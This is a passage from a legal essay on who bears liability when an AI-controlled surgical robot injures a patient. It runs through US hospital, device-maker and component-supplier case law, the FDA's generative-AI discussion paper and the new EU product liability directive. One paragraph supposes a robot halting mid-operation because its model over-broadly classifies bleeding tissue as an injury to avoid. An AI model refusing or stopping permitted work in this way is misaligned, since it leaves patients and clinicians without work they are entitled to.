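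In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a judgment of $110,000 against a hospital where a patient had developed gangrene. The doctor had settled for $40,000. The hospital argued that only a licensed individual can practise medicine, so it had no power to command or forbid anything a doctor did. The court disagreed. Justice Schaefer (1965) found that the evidence supported the verdict on either of two grounds. The hospital had too few nurses trained to recognise the gangrene and raise the alarm, and it had neither reviewed the doctor's work nor required him to consult a specialist.

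The hospital had also argued that the court should judge it by the customary care of hospitals in its community. Schaefer replied that custom is useful evidence but never settles the matter, because a whole profession may lag behind. This could matter a great deal for robots, because few hospitals are likely to have an established way of checking a new version of a surgical AI model. Under *Darling*, a hospital could not defend itself merely by showing that other hospitals don't check either.

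In 1991, Pennsylvania's highest court adopted the same theory, calling it corporate negligence. Linda Thompson, who was on blood thinners, was a patient after a car accident. She bled into her brain and lost the use of her left side, while her chart recorded the decline for days. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital*, Justice Zappala (1991) listed four duties that a hospital owes directly to its patients. A hospital must keep its facilities and equipment safe, select and retain competent doctors, oversee everyone who practises medicine there, and adopt and enforce adequate rules. The patient does not have to prove that any particular doctor was careless, but must show that the hospital knew or should have known about the danger.

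Such claims do not always reach a jury. In one Pennsylvania case, the trial court kept a corporate negligence claim from the jurors, even though the state had allowed these claims for over 30 years. Judge Kunselman (2023) dissented on appeal.

### Why hospitals usually escape strict product liability

Corporate negligence does not make a hospital liable for a defect it had no reason to suspect. Strict product liability covers such defects, but it applies to sellers, and courts usually treat a hospital as a service provider.

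Albert Cafazzo received a jaw implant in 1986 that turned out to be defective. The manufacturer was bankrupt, so he sued the surgeon and the hospital. Justice Montemuro (1995), in *Cafazzo v. Central Medical Health Services, Inc*, rejected the claim for Pennsylvania's highest court. He reasoned that patients come to hospitals for treatment, and that if hospitals counted as sellers, they would be strictly liable for everything "from CT scanners to cotton balls". He also doubted that liability would make implants safer, since hospitals do not design them and rely on the FDA's assurances. A hospital that carelessly chose a bad product would still be liable in negligence.

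South Carolina courts have also refused to hold healthcare providers strictly liable for devices used in treatment. The exceptions are marginal. A Texas court held a hospital strictly liable for a gown that caught fire when a lighted match fell on it, and AORN's *Medical Malpractice* describes a Connecticut ruling suggesting that facilities could face product claims if they charge patients for drugs or devices.

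A surgical robot fits the service rule even better than an implant does, because the patient never takes it home. But one of Montemuro's reasons may weaken over time. He saw no continuing relationship that would let a hospital influence how the manufacturer makes its products. A hospital would have such a relationship if it supplied recordings of its operations to train the next version of a model, perhaps in return for a discount.

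### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

In September 2008 Dr Scott Bildsten used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's cancerous prostate at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State. The da Vinci has no autonomy, so the lawsuit that followed was about training and warnings. Bildsten had done 80 to 100 of these operations by open surgery. He had done two with the robot, both supervised by an experienced surgeon, called a proctor, and Taylor's was his first robotic operation without one.

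Harrison required two proctored operations, while two other Washington hospitals required three and four. Intuitive, the robot's maker, estimated that a surgeon needs 20 to 30 operations to become comfortable with it, according to Judge Melnick (2015), in *Josette Taylor, Estate Of Fred E Taylor, Deceased V Intuitive Surgical Inc*. Some researchers put the figure at 150 to 250.

Intuitive advised beginners to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier surgery on the lower abdomen, and to tilt them steeply head down. Taylor's index was 39, he had had three such operations, and he was too heavy for the steep tilt. After several hours Bildsten could not see well enough and switched to open surgery. According to Melnick, Bildsten then tore the rectal wall with his finger, but the state's Supreme Court later said the tear happened before the switch. Taylor suffered an infection,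 kidney failure and lasting disability, and died four years later.

The surgeon, his practice and the hospital settled. Taylor's widow went to trial against Intuitive alone, seeking $8.45 million, according to Design World's *Court says da Vinci manufacturer is obligated to warn hospitals about risks*. The judge told the jurors that Intuitive had a duty to warn the surgeon and that they should consider whether it had been negligent. He refused to tell them that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with Intuitive.

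An appeals court upheld the verdict, two judges to one. Melnick reasoned that only the surgeon had examined the patient and made a medical judgment about him, so only the surgeon was a learned intermediary. In February 2017 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three and ordered a new trial, according to the Associated Press' *Justices*.

Justice Owens (2017), in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, started from the state's product liability statute, which requires adequate warnings "with the product". The hospital had bought the product, so the maker owed it those warnings. The learned intermediary doctrine did not change this, because it concerns warnings meant for the patient, and a surgeon has no duty to pass a maker's warnings to the hospital. Owens compared the hospital to an airline, which needs a copy of the aircraft manual as much as its pilots do. A hospital that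 knew the risks could require more proctored operations before letting a surgeon work alone.

The court also held that strict liability governs whether a warning was adequate, so a maker cannot defend a poor warning by showing that it took reasonable care. But Intuitive still had a strong defence, because Bildsten had ignored specific warnings and the jury could treat his negligence as a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability.

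Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive had to warn the hospital but argued in dissent that only the hospital could sue if Intuitive failed to do so. Defence lawyers also disliked the decision. Yeary (2017) called the decision bizarre and the duty it created unique. Heller, in *Three Questions Raised by Decision Expanding Failure to Warn Manufacturer Liability*, imagines a surgeon who ignores a maker's warnings and injures two patients, one at a hospital the maker warned and one at a hospital it didn't. Heller thinks it unjust that only the second patient could recover from the maker. But the statute requires the patient to prove that the missing warning caused the injury. If the warned hospital let the same surgeon operate, the second patient will struggle to show that a warning would have prevented the injury.

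*Taylor* interprets one state's statute, and courts elsewhere are free to disagree.

### When the model changes after the sale

A da Vinci surgical robot in 2008 changed little from month to month. A hospital's required number of proctored operations makes sense only if the robot stays roughly the same afterwards. When a new version of the model changes how the robot behaves, some of the surgeon's experience was in effect with a different machine, and the hospital needs to know about the change to decide whether its training rules still suffice.

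It is unclear how *Taylor* would apply to such an update. The statute separates warnings supplied with a product from later warnings, which go to "product users" and require only reasonable care. If the update counts as a new product, the device maker must supply the hospital with adequate warnings alongside it, under strict liability. If it counts as a change to an old product, the maker can more easily argue that it did enough. Treating the update as a new product seems better when the update itself creates the danger, because the maker can easily attach a warning to it. The warning should describe the change in behaviour, since a hospital cannot act on a phrase like "improved performance".

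A proper warning also increases the hospital's risk of liability, because the hospital can no longer say that it did not know, which is the main limit on corporate negligence in *Thompson*. It must respond sensibly, for example by delaying the update, requiring a proctor for the next few operations or telling surgeons to X-ray the ducts. This added risk may be partly why the Washington State Hospital Association filed a brief supporting Intuitive, although its stated argument was that hospitals are not best placed to choose a patient's procedure. If the robot installs updates automatically, a warned hospital may have no option except to stop using it.

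### What hospitals cannot see or test

A hospital knows very little about how the model works, since it did not train it and sees only the test results that the companies choose to share. But negligence law requires a hospital only to make reasonable use of the information it can get. The hospital can find out which version is running, ask what has changed and read its own incident reports.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, would base legal responsibility partly on whether the institution has validated the system. Berz also argues that courts may draw adverse inferences against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information within its control. A court could therefore draw an inference against a hospital that lost its own records, or in a hospital's favor if its supplier withheld test results.

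A hospital can ask about an update much more easily than it can test one. Suppose the new version doubles the rate of wrong targets from one in 400 operations to two in 400, as the replay suggested. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the difference reliably would take more than 9,000 operations with each version. Hardly any hospital could do that, though a device maker with many customers might. Because a hospital can notice an alarming event but usually can't measure how often such events happen, there is good reason not to make it pay for every fault in the model. That does not excuse ignoring a near miss, since a single report is enough reason to watch the video.

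Small hospitals have fewer staff for this work. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) recommends that healthcare organisations match their monitoring to the liability risk of each tool. A small hospital could then spend little on monitoring scheduling software and more on monitoring a surgical robot. (The brief also advises negotiating licences carefully, and hospitals and AI companies already disagree over the terms.) A small hospital could also wait a few weeks before installing an update and let larger ones find the problems, although this stops working if every hospital waits.

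Some hospitals would respond to liability by not buying the robot. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, an article on Romanian practice, warns that placing all the responsibility on hospitals would make them reluctant to adopt AI at all. How much patients would lose depends on what they would get instead. Surgeons already remove gallbladders routinely without autonomous robots, so a hospital that declines to buy one does its patients little harm. Liability could do real damage if it kept hospitals from buying the clot-removing robots that ARPA-H is funding, because a stroke patient far from a specialist may not otherwise get treatment in time.

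### The hospital's share in the gallbladder case

The unread report is the patient's best evidence against the hospital because it described almost exactly the mistake that later caused the injury. A jury could find that the hospital should have known about the danger and that its rules for reading reports were inadequate. The hospital would argue that four days is not long. It could show how quickly other hospitals read such reports, but under *Darling* that evidence would not be conclusive. The patient would also have to prove that reading the report promptly would probably have prevented the injury, for instance because the hospital would have suspended the robot or told its surgeons to X-ray the ducts.

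The equipment office's failure to pass on the notice is weaker evidence. The notice mentioned only better performance, so a surgeon who read it might have trusted the robot more, but would at least have known that the model had changed.

In a state that followed *Taylor*, the patient could also sue the device maker for failing to warn the hospital about the pauses. The company's best defence would be that the hospital was careless, and it would again argue that a better notice would have made no difference.

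If the surgeon is an employee, the hospital is also liable for the surgeon's share. In the earlier example, that would raise what the hospital owes from 20% to 30%, or $600,000 of the $2 million, even where each party owes only its own share. If the surgeon is independent, the hospital's liability depends much more on what it did. If its staff had read the report the day it arrived and told every surgeon to X-ray the ducts before letting the robot cut, and this independent surgeon had ignored the instruction, the hospital would probably owe the patient nothing.

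## The view that the device maker should answer and the model developer should not

On this view, the device maker should be liable for a defective robot, and the model developer should be liable only if the model itself is defective or the developer helped to design the robot. The surgeon and the hospital had no say in how the robot selects a duct. The device maker chose the general-purpose model, decided to use it for gallbladder surgery, trained it further on surgical recordings, tested the finished robot and sold it. It could have rejected the update or added a compulsory stop before each cut. The model developer supplies the same model for warehouses, kitchens and perhaps thousands of other uses, and may have no staff who can distinguish the bile ducts.

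The rule also puts the risk on a company that can estimate it. A device maker knows roughly how many gallbladders its robots will remove and how much a surgical injury costs, so it can buy insurance and include the premium in the price. A developer that was liable for every use of its model would have to study each customer's business or stop selling to the riskier ones. It might well drop medical robots first, since they would probably bring many lawsuits relative to their revenue.

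Doctors and hospitals would welcome part of this view. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that provider groups have lobbied the FDA to make tech companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the tools' makers are best equipped to evaluate them. But "tech companies" could mean the device maker, the model developer or both, and American law treats the two quite differently.

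### The component supplier rule

Courts developed a rule for component suppliers long before AI, in cases about motors, valves and chains. Under Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the seller of a component is liable in two situations. The first is when the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. The law professor David Fischer (2002) cites an example from the previous Restatement, in which a seller supplies raw coffee beans contaminated with arsenic. The second is when the seller "substantially participates" in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

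A factory accident in Memphis shows how a sound component can end up in a dangerous machine. McArthur Davis worked on a line of metal presses made by Komatsu. Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything broke it. Another company had drawn up the layout to the factory's specifications. That layout placed a robotic unloader inside the last press's beam, so the factory had to switch off that curtain to run the line. Davis reached through the disabled light curtain to remove a metal scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed Davis's hand.

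A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, and an appeals court asked Tennessee's Supreme Court whether state law recognised the component supplier rule. Justice Drowota (2001), in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al*, answered that it did, and that every court to consider the issue had adopted the rule. He endorsed the Restatement's reasoning that, without the rule, a supplier would have to scrutinise products it had no role in developing and learn enough to second-guess the company already responsible for them.

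Drowota also adopted the Restatement's official comment on what counts as substantial participation. A supplier participates if the manufacturer invites it to design a component specifically for the product, or to help change the product so that the component fits. Playing a substantial role in choosing the component also counts. Building a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice about it does not. Advice and participation may be hard to tell apart for AI companies, since a developer's engineers often help large customers adapt a model.

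Two related defences limit a supplier's duty to warn. The bulk supplier defence covers a company that sells a material in quantity to a manufacturer and has no practical way to reach the people who eventually use the product. The sophisticated purchaser defence covers sales to a buyer that already understands the danger. Where these defences apply, a supplier meets its duty by informing the buyer. The component supplier rule goes further, because the supplier of a sound, multi-purpose component owes the end user no warning to begin with.

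### The jaw-implant cases

The best-known test of the rule in medicine involved jaw-joint implants. Charles Homsy, a former DuPont research engineer according to *Rynders v. Ei Du Pont De Nemours & Company*, invented Proplast at a Houston hospital in the late 1960s. Proplast was a spongy implant material made partly from DuPont's Teflon. His company, Vitek, later moulded it into the jaw implants and covered one side with a Teflon film to protect it from wear. An implant sold for at least $50 and contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's materials.

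In 1967 DuPont wrote to the hospital that it did not make Teflon for medical use and had not done the necessary long-term studies. It also cited reports that pure Teflon implants tended to disintegrate in weight-bearing joints. Homsy replied that DuPont's account of the research was "crucially incomplete" and that he had solved the problem. DuPont made the hospital sign a disclaimer, then filled the order. Ten years later it had Homsy sign a similar statement on behalf of Vitek.

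The FDA authorised the jaw implants in 1983. By the end of the decade the film was wearing into particles, and patients were in pain as the implants abraded the surrounding bone. DuPont stopped supplying Vitek in November 1989, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and the FDA ordered the implants off the market in January 1991. Homsy left the country, according to Bexis (2009). In Louisiana, 675 patients joined a lawsuit whose defendants included a dentist who had advised Vitek. Many others sued DuPont, which had the money to pay damages.

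DuPont won nearly all the Vitek cases against it. An Oregon trial court ordered it to pay one patient $468,000 for failing to warn, but DuPont told the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet, which covered the verdict in *DuPont*, that 71 other cases had been dismissed. Oregon's appeals court later sided with DuPont, and a federal appeals court then decided about 280 consolidated cases in the company's favour.

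Judge Bowman (1996), in *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation*, found that DuPont's Teflon film was not itself defective. It had many safe industrial uses, and the mistake was Vitek's use of it in a jaw implant. The patients argued that DuPont could foresee this use, but Bowman held that foreseeability was irrelevant, because otherwise a supplier would need an expert in every customer's line of business. On the claim of defective design, he quoted another court, "If Du Pont had designed Teflon otherwise, it would not have been Teflon." The trial court had also accepted the bulk-supplier and sophisticated-purchaser argument, but Bowman did not need it to reach his decision.

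He did note that a supplier that did not make the finished product may still be strictly liable if it designed the part specially for a particular use or exercised some control over the final product's design, but DuPont had done neither.

Judge Heaney dissented. He agreed that suppliers should not have to research every possible use of their products, but thought a jury could find that DuPont already knew about this use. There was evidence that DuPont knew where the film was going and that Teflon could break up in a load-bearing implant, whatever its design. Heaney would have let a jury decide whether DuPont should have refused to sell the film or given Vitek better warnings.

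His argument is the better one for a supplier that has such knowledge, since that supplier can't use the usual excuse of having thousands of customers. But it is a minority position, and proving knowledge can be difficult. In *Anguiano v. E.I. Du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1995), the Ninth Circuit held that a supplier's knowledge of the danger of Teflon in artificial hips did not prove that it knew of the danger in jaw implants.

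### The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act

Despite winning, DuPont announced that it would stop selling materials for permanent implants. The U.S. Congress responded with the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. Congress found that courts had very rarely held suppliers liable, but that some suppliers had left the market anyway, partly because of the cost of defending themselves. The Act therefore gives suppliers a quick way to get out of a lawsuit as well as a defence.

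The Act protects companies that supply raw materials or component parts for implants, including companies that license others to make those materials or parts. A protected supplier can be liable only if it is also the implant's manufacturer, sold the implant itself, or caused the harm by supplying something that did not meet the contract or the agreed specifications. Whether it counts as the manufacturer depends mainly on whether it had to register with the FDA and list the implant there. The Act does not protect suppliers against claims by patients who blame the silicone in silicone-gel breast implants.

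A supplier can ask for dismissal at the start, and the patient usually cannot demand the supplier's internal documents while the court considers the request. The patient must normally sue the manufacturer too. After a final judgment against the manufacturer, either side has 90 days to ask the court to bring the supplier back into the case. The court may agree to a patient's request if it finds that the supplier's negligence or intentional wrongdoing caused the harm and that the other defendants probably cannot pay in full. This is a weak remedy for the Vitek problem, because a supplier brought back is liable only as far as other law allows, and under Bowman's ruling DuPont owed the patients no duty.

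The Act probably does not protect the developer of a model in a surgical robot. Its definition of an implant is broad and includes devices intended to "remain in contact with" internal tissue through a surgical opening for less than 30 days. A lawyer could argue that this covers a robot's instruments, which might touch internal tissue for an hour. But a component part must be a "manufactured piece of an implant", and a model running on a computer beside the operating table does not fit that description well. The Act's findings concern materials that touch internal tissue and that suppliers might stop selling. A developer that wanted this protection would probably have to ask Congress for a new law.

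### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA also starts from the finished device. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new content such as text or images. According to the agency's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to carry out its ideas. Most of the examples involve medical advice, but according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA also raises questions about AI agents that control another medical device. The definition of generative AI quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) includes "other digital content", and a model that writes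 arm movements as text tokens could fit that definition.

The paper sorts device functions along two axes. The first is how independently the function acts. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four steps: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, taking an action under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The second axis is how serious the consequences are if somebody relies on a wrong output. For instance, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The gallbladder robot would be at the third step on the first axis and towards the severe end of the second. The practical effect is unclear because the FDA does not say how much evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to the existing risk classes for devices, as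 Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, quotes the agency in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) as wanting to evaluate the final device as people will use it, "not the foundation model standing alone". The device sponsor, meaning the company that applies for authorisation, therefore could not rely on the model developer's good results on general tests. It would have to show that its own robot is safe and effective.

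That becomes harder when another company can change the model. The FDA asks how sponsors should detect such changes and judge their effects. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of possible controls, from a record in the sponsor's quality system to FDA authorisation before the new version goes into use. A predetermined change control plan falls between these two. It lets a sponsor describe future changes in advance and then make them without a new application, but such a plan is difficult to write when somebody else will choose the changes. The sponsor could also repeat its original tests after each update. Innolitics has proposed running them every night to catch unannounced changes. This should reveal that a model has changed, but a test set with only a few patients whose ducts run side by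 side would still provide little evidence about the risk to those patients.

The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, in which a model developer would give the agency confidential information about its model, such as the origins of the training data, known failure modes and commitments to give notice of updates. With the developer's permission, a sponsor could refer to the file in its application. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) summarises a MedTech Dive interview in which a lawyer compares this arrangement to the way a maker of gel capsules can show the FDA its recipe without showing the drug company. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use or change the sponsor's burden of proof.

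FDA reviewers might learn about a weakness that the device maker never sees. That is awkward for liability, because the sophisticated-purchaser defence makes sense only if the purchaser has the information. Perhaps few developers will file anyway, since the FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose", as Innolitics quotes it.

The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is a business federation whose members include both device makers and model providers. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence to require, but opposes turning them into a new classification system. The Chamber wants clearer criteria for placing a device on the grid. It also wants the consequences axis to reflect whether a qualified person reviews the output before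 anyone acts on it, though a surgeon with three seconds to press a pedal could hardly do such a review.

None of this determines who pays an injured patient. The sponsor must satisfy the FDA to sell the robot, but a liability claim depends on duties to the patient, mostly under state law. A developer with no duties to the FDA can still be negligent. Unless federal law displaces the claim, a jury can also find a robot defective even if its maker met all its duties to the FDA. A court may, but need not, treat the sponsor's duty as evidence that the device maker was expected to do the testing. For implants, Congress made a supplier's liability depend partly on FDA registration, but it has made no such rule for models.

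### Where a model differs from a polymer

The comparison with Teflon is strongest on general use. The model in the gallbladder case paused less often when two similar objects lay close together. That may be an improvement in a warehouse, where a wrong choice usually wastes a few seconds, but a hazard inside a patient. Teflon likewise suited frying pans but worked badly in jaw implants. A court that follows Bowman would see the model as a sound component that the device maker put to an unsuitable use.

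His other argument, that a different Teflon would not have been Teflon, is much less convincing for a model. The developer could have kept the old version available, or added a setting that made the robot pause more often, and still have been selling a general-purpose model. An injured patient can therefore point to an alternative design, which the jaw-implant patients could not. This helps the patient under the first way of holding a supplier liable, but the patient would still have to show that the model was defective as a component and not merely unsuitable for surgery.

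Teflon also did not change after Vitek bought it. When a developer releases a new version and the device maker tests it before installing it, each version is much like a new shipment, and the rule can work as before. But some developers run the model on their own servers and can change it there. If a developer did this without telling the device maker, the robot would contain a component the device maker had never tested. The usual reason for protecting suppliers, that the manufacturer can better evaluate the part in its final use, would no longer hold. A court might also say that the developer had exercised some control over the design of the final product, which is one of Bowman's exceptions.

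A model's ability to make decisions seems to matter less in law than one might expect. A thermostat also decides when to act, in a limited sense, and it is still a component. The practical difficulty is locating the defect. In the jaw-implant cases, it was clear that the film had broken up and that Vitek had chosen it, and the dispute was over whether DuPont was liable too. When a robot cuts the wrong duct, the cause may lie in the developer's general training, the device maker's surgical training or the way the two interact. The component supplier rule requires a court to separate the component's faults from those of the integration, but the evidence may not allow this when both companies have trained the model.

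A model can also refuse instructions, and its developer usually decides when, whereas DuPont's only comparable power was to stop selling. Hall Render notes that a general-purpose model may affect a device's refusals and other safety-critical behaviour, while the sponsor has limited access to information about the model. Suppose a robot stopped halfway through an operation because the developer had trained the model to avoid injuring people and the model classified images of bleeding tissue as an injury. The device maker should have tested for this, but the failure would have been caused by the developer's design choice, which the device maker might have had no way to remove.

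Homsy was also an expert buyer. He had worked for DuPont, knew the research and argued with the company about it. Not every robotics company will know as much about its supplier's model, particularly if the developer keeps the training data and test results secret. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), which applies the law on component suppliers to AI, proposes that courts consider the parties' relative expertise, whether a supplier should have foreseen the specific use, and the stage of a system's life cycle at which safety measures would be most efficient. These factors are sensible, but using them would replace a fairly predictable rule with case-by-case judgment and give foreseeability a role that Bowman denied it.

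Courts have hardly tested any of this on AI so far, though a federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot, allowed a claim against an alleged component supplier to proceed.

### The device maker and the developer in the gallbladder case

The patient has a strong claim against the device maker. Engineering a compulsory stop before each cut would have cost a tenth as much as this one injury. The device maker relied on pauses as a safeguard and taught surgeons to expect them. It had read that the new version paused less, but left the change out of its notice. Its best argument is that the replay included too few patients with side-by-side ducts to show that the new version was worse. But because there were so few and the possible injury was so serious, a careful company would have tested more or added the stop.

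The developer would probably not be liable under the component supplier rule. The new version made fewer errors on the tasks the developer tested, so it is hard to call the model defective in itself. The developer took no part in designing the robot, and writing release notes is not substantial participation. The developer knew that the device maker used the model for surgery, but that would not have been enough for Bowman.

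Even Heaney's dissent might not help the patient much. He would hold a supplier responsible if it knew that its product would be dangerous in a particular use no matter what the manufacturer did. The developer knew that the model paused less, but it had no surgical results, and the manufacturer could have made the robot considerably safer by adding a compulsory stop.

The developer is in a weaker position if it must rely on having informed a sophisticated purchaser. DuPont's 1967 letter described the danger and cited the studies. The developer's release notes presented the change as an improvement, "fewer unnecessary pauses", and did not mention similar objects lying close together, although its staff had noticed that issue. The developer would reply that any company using the pauses as a safeguard should have asked what the phrase meant.

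The result could change if the developer had sold a version trained for surgery, or if its engineers had worked with the device maker on how the robot selects a duct. The patient could then argue that the developer had designed the component for this use or substantially participated in the integration. Nvidia's surgical models suggest that such cases may become common. The component supplier rule most protects a developer that takes no part in adapting its model for surgery, which is a questionable incentive if its engineers understand the model best.

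Excusing the developer also raises what the other parties owe. In the earlier illustration, the jury gave the developer 20% of the responsibility, or $400,000. If the jury instead divides that share among the others in proportion, the device maker owes $1.25 million, the hospital $500,000 and the surgeon $250,000. The patient still receives the full $2 million. But if the device maker is an uninsured start-up that has gone bankrupt, as Vitek did, the hospital and the surgeon must cover the full amount under joint and several liability. In a state where each party owes only its own share, the patient collects just $750,000. The developer pays nothing in either case, even though it may be one of the richest companies in the world.

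## The view that the model developer should share liability

The component supplier rule makes sense when the buyer of a part can find out what it needs to know about it. With a general-purpose model, much of that knowledge stays with the developer. In the gallbladder case, the developer's staff had seen when the pauses became rarer, while the device maker had only a vague release note.

The developer is also the only party that can change the model's general training. A device maker can train the model further or put limits around it, but only for its own robot, whereas one correction by the developer can reach every robot built on the model. A developer with several medical customers might also notice a pattern in their complaints that no single device maker could see. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users know best how they will use an AI system, but may not know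 about failures that somebody further up the supply chain has found. A developer that is never liable has little reason to ask how its model behaves in surgery. If the developer and the device maker are both liable, each has a reason to tell the other what it knows.

Developers are also often much richer than their customers. When Vitek went bankrupt, most of its patients learned that DuPont owed them nothing, and a failed robotics start-up could leave patients in the same position. Wealth alone is a poor reason to make a company pay, but somebody has to bear the loss when the device maker can't. It seems fairer for that to be a developer that chose to supply a surgical robot company and earned money from it than the patient. Under this view, the device maker would still be liable, and whichever company paid the patient could recover part of the money from the other.

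### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Among American rulings, supporters of this view are most likely to cite one about a chatbot. In April 2023 Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, started using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI-generated characters. He became intensely attached to a character from *Game of Thrones*, spent more time alone in his room and quit his basketball team. He killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

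Google did not sell the app. But Garcia alleged that the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed the language model LaMDA while they were engineers at Google, and that Google had refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They began working on their start-up before they left Google. According to the complaint, the model underlying the app "was invented and initially built at Google". In 2023 Google's cloud business began supplying the start-up with specialised processors, and in August 2024 the start-up announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed its model and rehired both founders.

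In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied the component supplier rule from the Restatement. Google argued that none of its proprietary parts had gone into Character Technologies' app and that it had not substantially participated in any integration. The judge agreed that Google would not have supplied a component if the start-up had only used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. The judge found that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as a component manufacturer. The judge also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly helped distribute a defective product, because Google's employees had studied the dangers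 of LaMDA.

The reasoning on substantial participation seems weak. An app needs both processors and electricity, but supplying either one requires no decision about the app's design. The judge cited an earlier case in which a company designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, and that court held that this alone was not substantial participation in the car. It is hard to see why supplying processors should qualify when joint design work did not.

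Still, a surgical robot would fit the rule better than the app did. A developer that sells its model to a device maker has clearly supplied a component. The defendants also argued that the app was not a product and that its output was protected speech. Those arguments would be much weaker for a surgical robot, because a robot is plainly a product and cutting a bile duct is not speech. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025) explain in *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* that the court treated even the app as a product so far as the alleged defects lay in its design and not in the ideas it expressed.

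But *Garcia* proves little about who should win such a case. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. Google told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that it had not made the app or any component of it, and Garcia would have had to prove otherwise at trial. The decision also does not bind other courts. The two companies' relationship was also unusual, because the technology began inside Google, left with its inventors and then partly came back, as Eric Goldman's blog notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*.

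The case never produced a verdict on Google's role because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle it and several similar lawsuits. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they did not disclose the terms and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

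### The European Union's new rules

European law gives the patient a clearer route to the developer. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The directive originally gave the date as 9 December, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected.)

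The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs inside a device or on a remote server. A general-purpose model is therefore a product, and it becomes a component when a device maker builds it into a robot. If a defect in the model makes the robot defective, an injured patient can claim against both the model developer and the device maker without proving that either was careless.

Under European law, the developer is not liable if it proves that the robot's defect is due to the robot's design or to instructions the device maker gave the developer. American law makes much the same distinction between a defective component and a sound one used badly, but there the burden of proof usually falls on the patient.

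Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually defend itself by showing that the product had no defect when it went on sale. The new directive limits that defence for as long as the manufacturer keeps control of the product, for instance because it can still send out software updates. A company can therefore be liable years after the sale for a bad update, or for failing to supply one that the product needs to stay safe. The rule fits general-purpose models well because some of the riskiest changes may come after the hospital has bought the robot.

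If both companies are liable, their liability is joint and several, so the patient can claim full compensation from either. A mistake by the surgeon does not reduce what the companies owe the patient. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other, a right European lawyers call recourse. A device maker that has waived this right by contract cannot use it against a small software supplier, but this exception would not protect a large model developer.

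### Evidence and presumptions

The patient must still prove the defect, the injury and the causal link. The directive makes this easier, partly by letting a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that courts must also be able to order the company to present that evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling it specially. This is a big change in countries where the parties to a lawsuit have traditionally seen few of each other's documents. American patients already have broad rights to such documents if their claim survives a motion to dismiss.

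The directive also requires courts to presume, in some cases, what the patient would otherwise have to prove. A court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence when ordered to, if the product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury the patient suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctions during reasonably foreseeable use. If the product is defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

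Another presumption might matter most for robots. It applies when technical or scientific complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult for a patient to prove, even after disclosure. The patient then needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The directive's preamble gives innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples of such complexity, and a robot controlled by a general-purpose model involves both. The companies can rebut any of these presumptions.

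### National laws and the abandoned AI proposal

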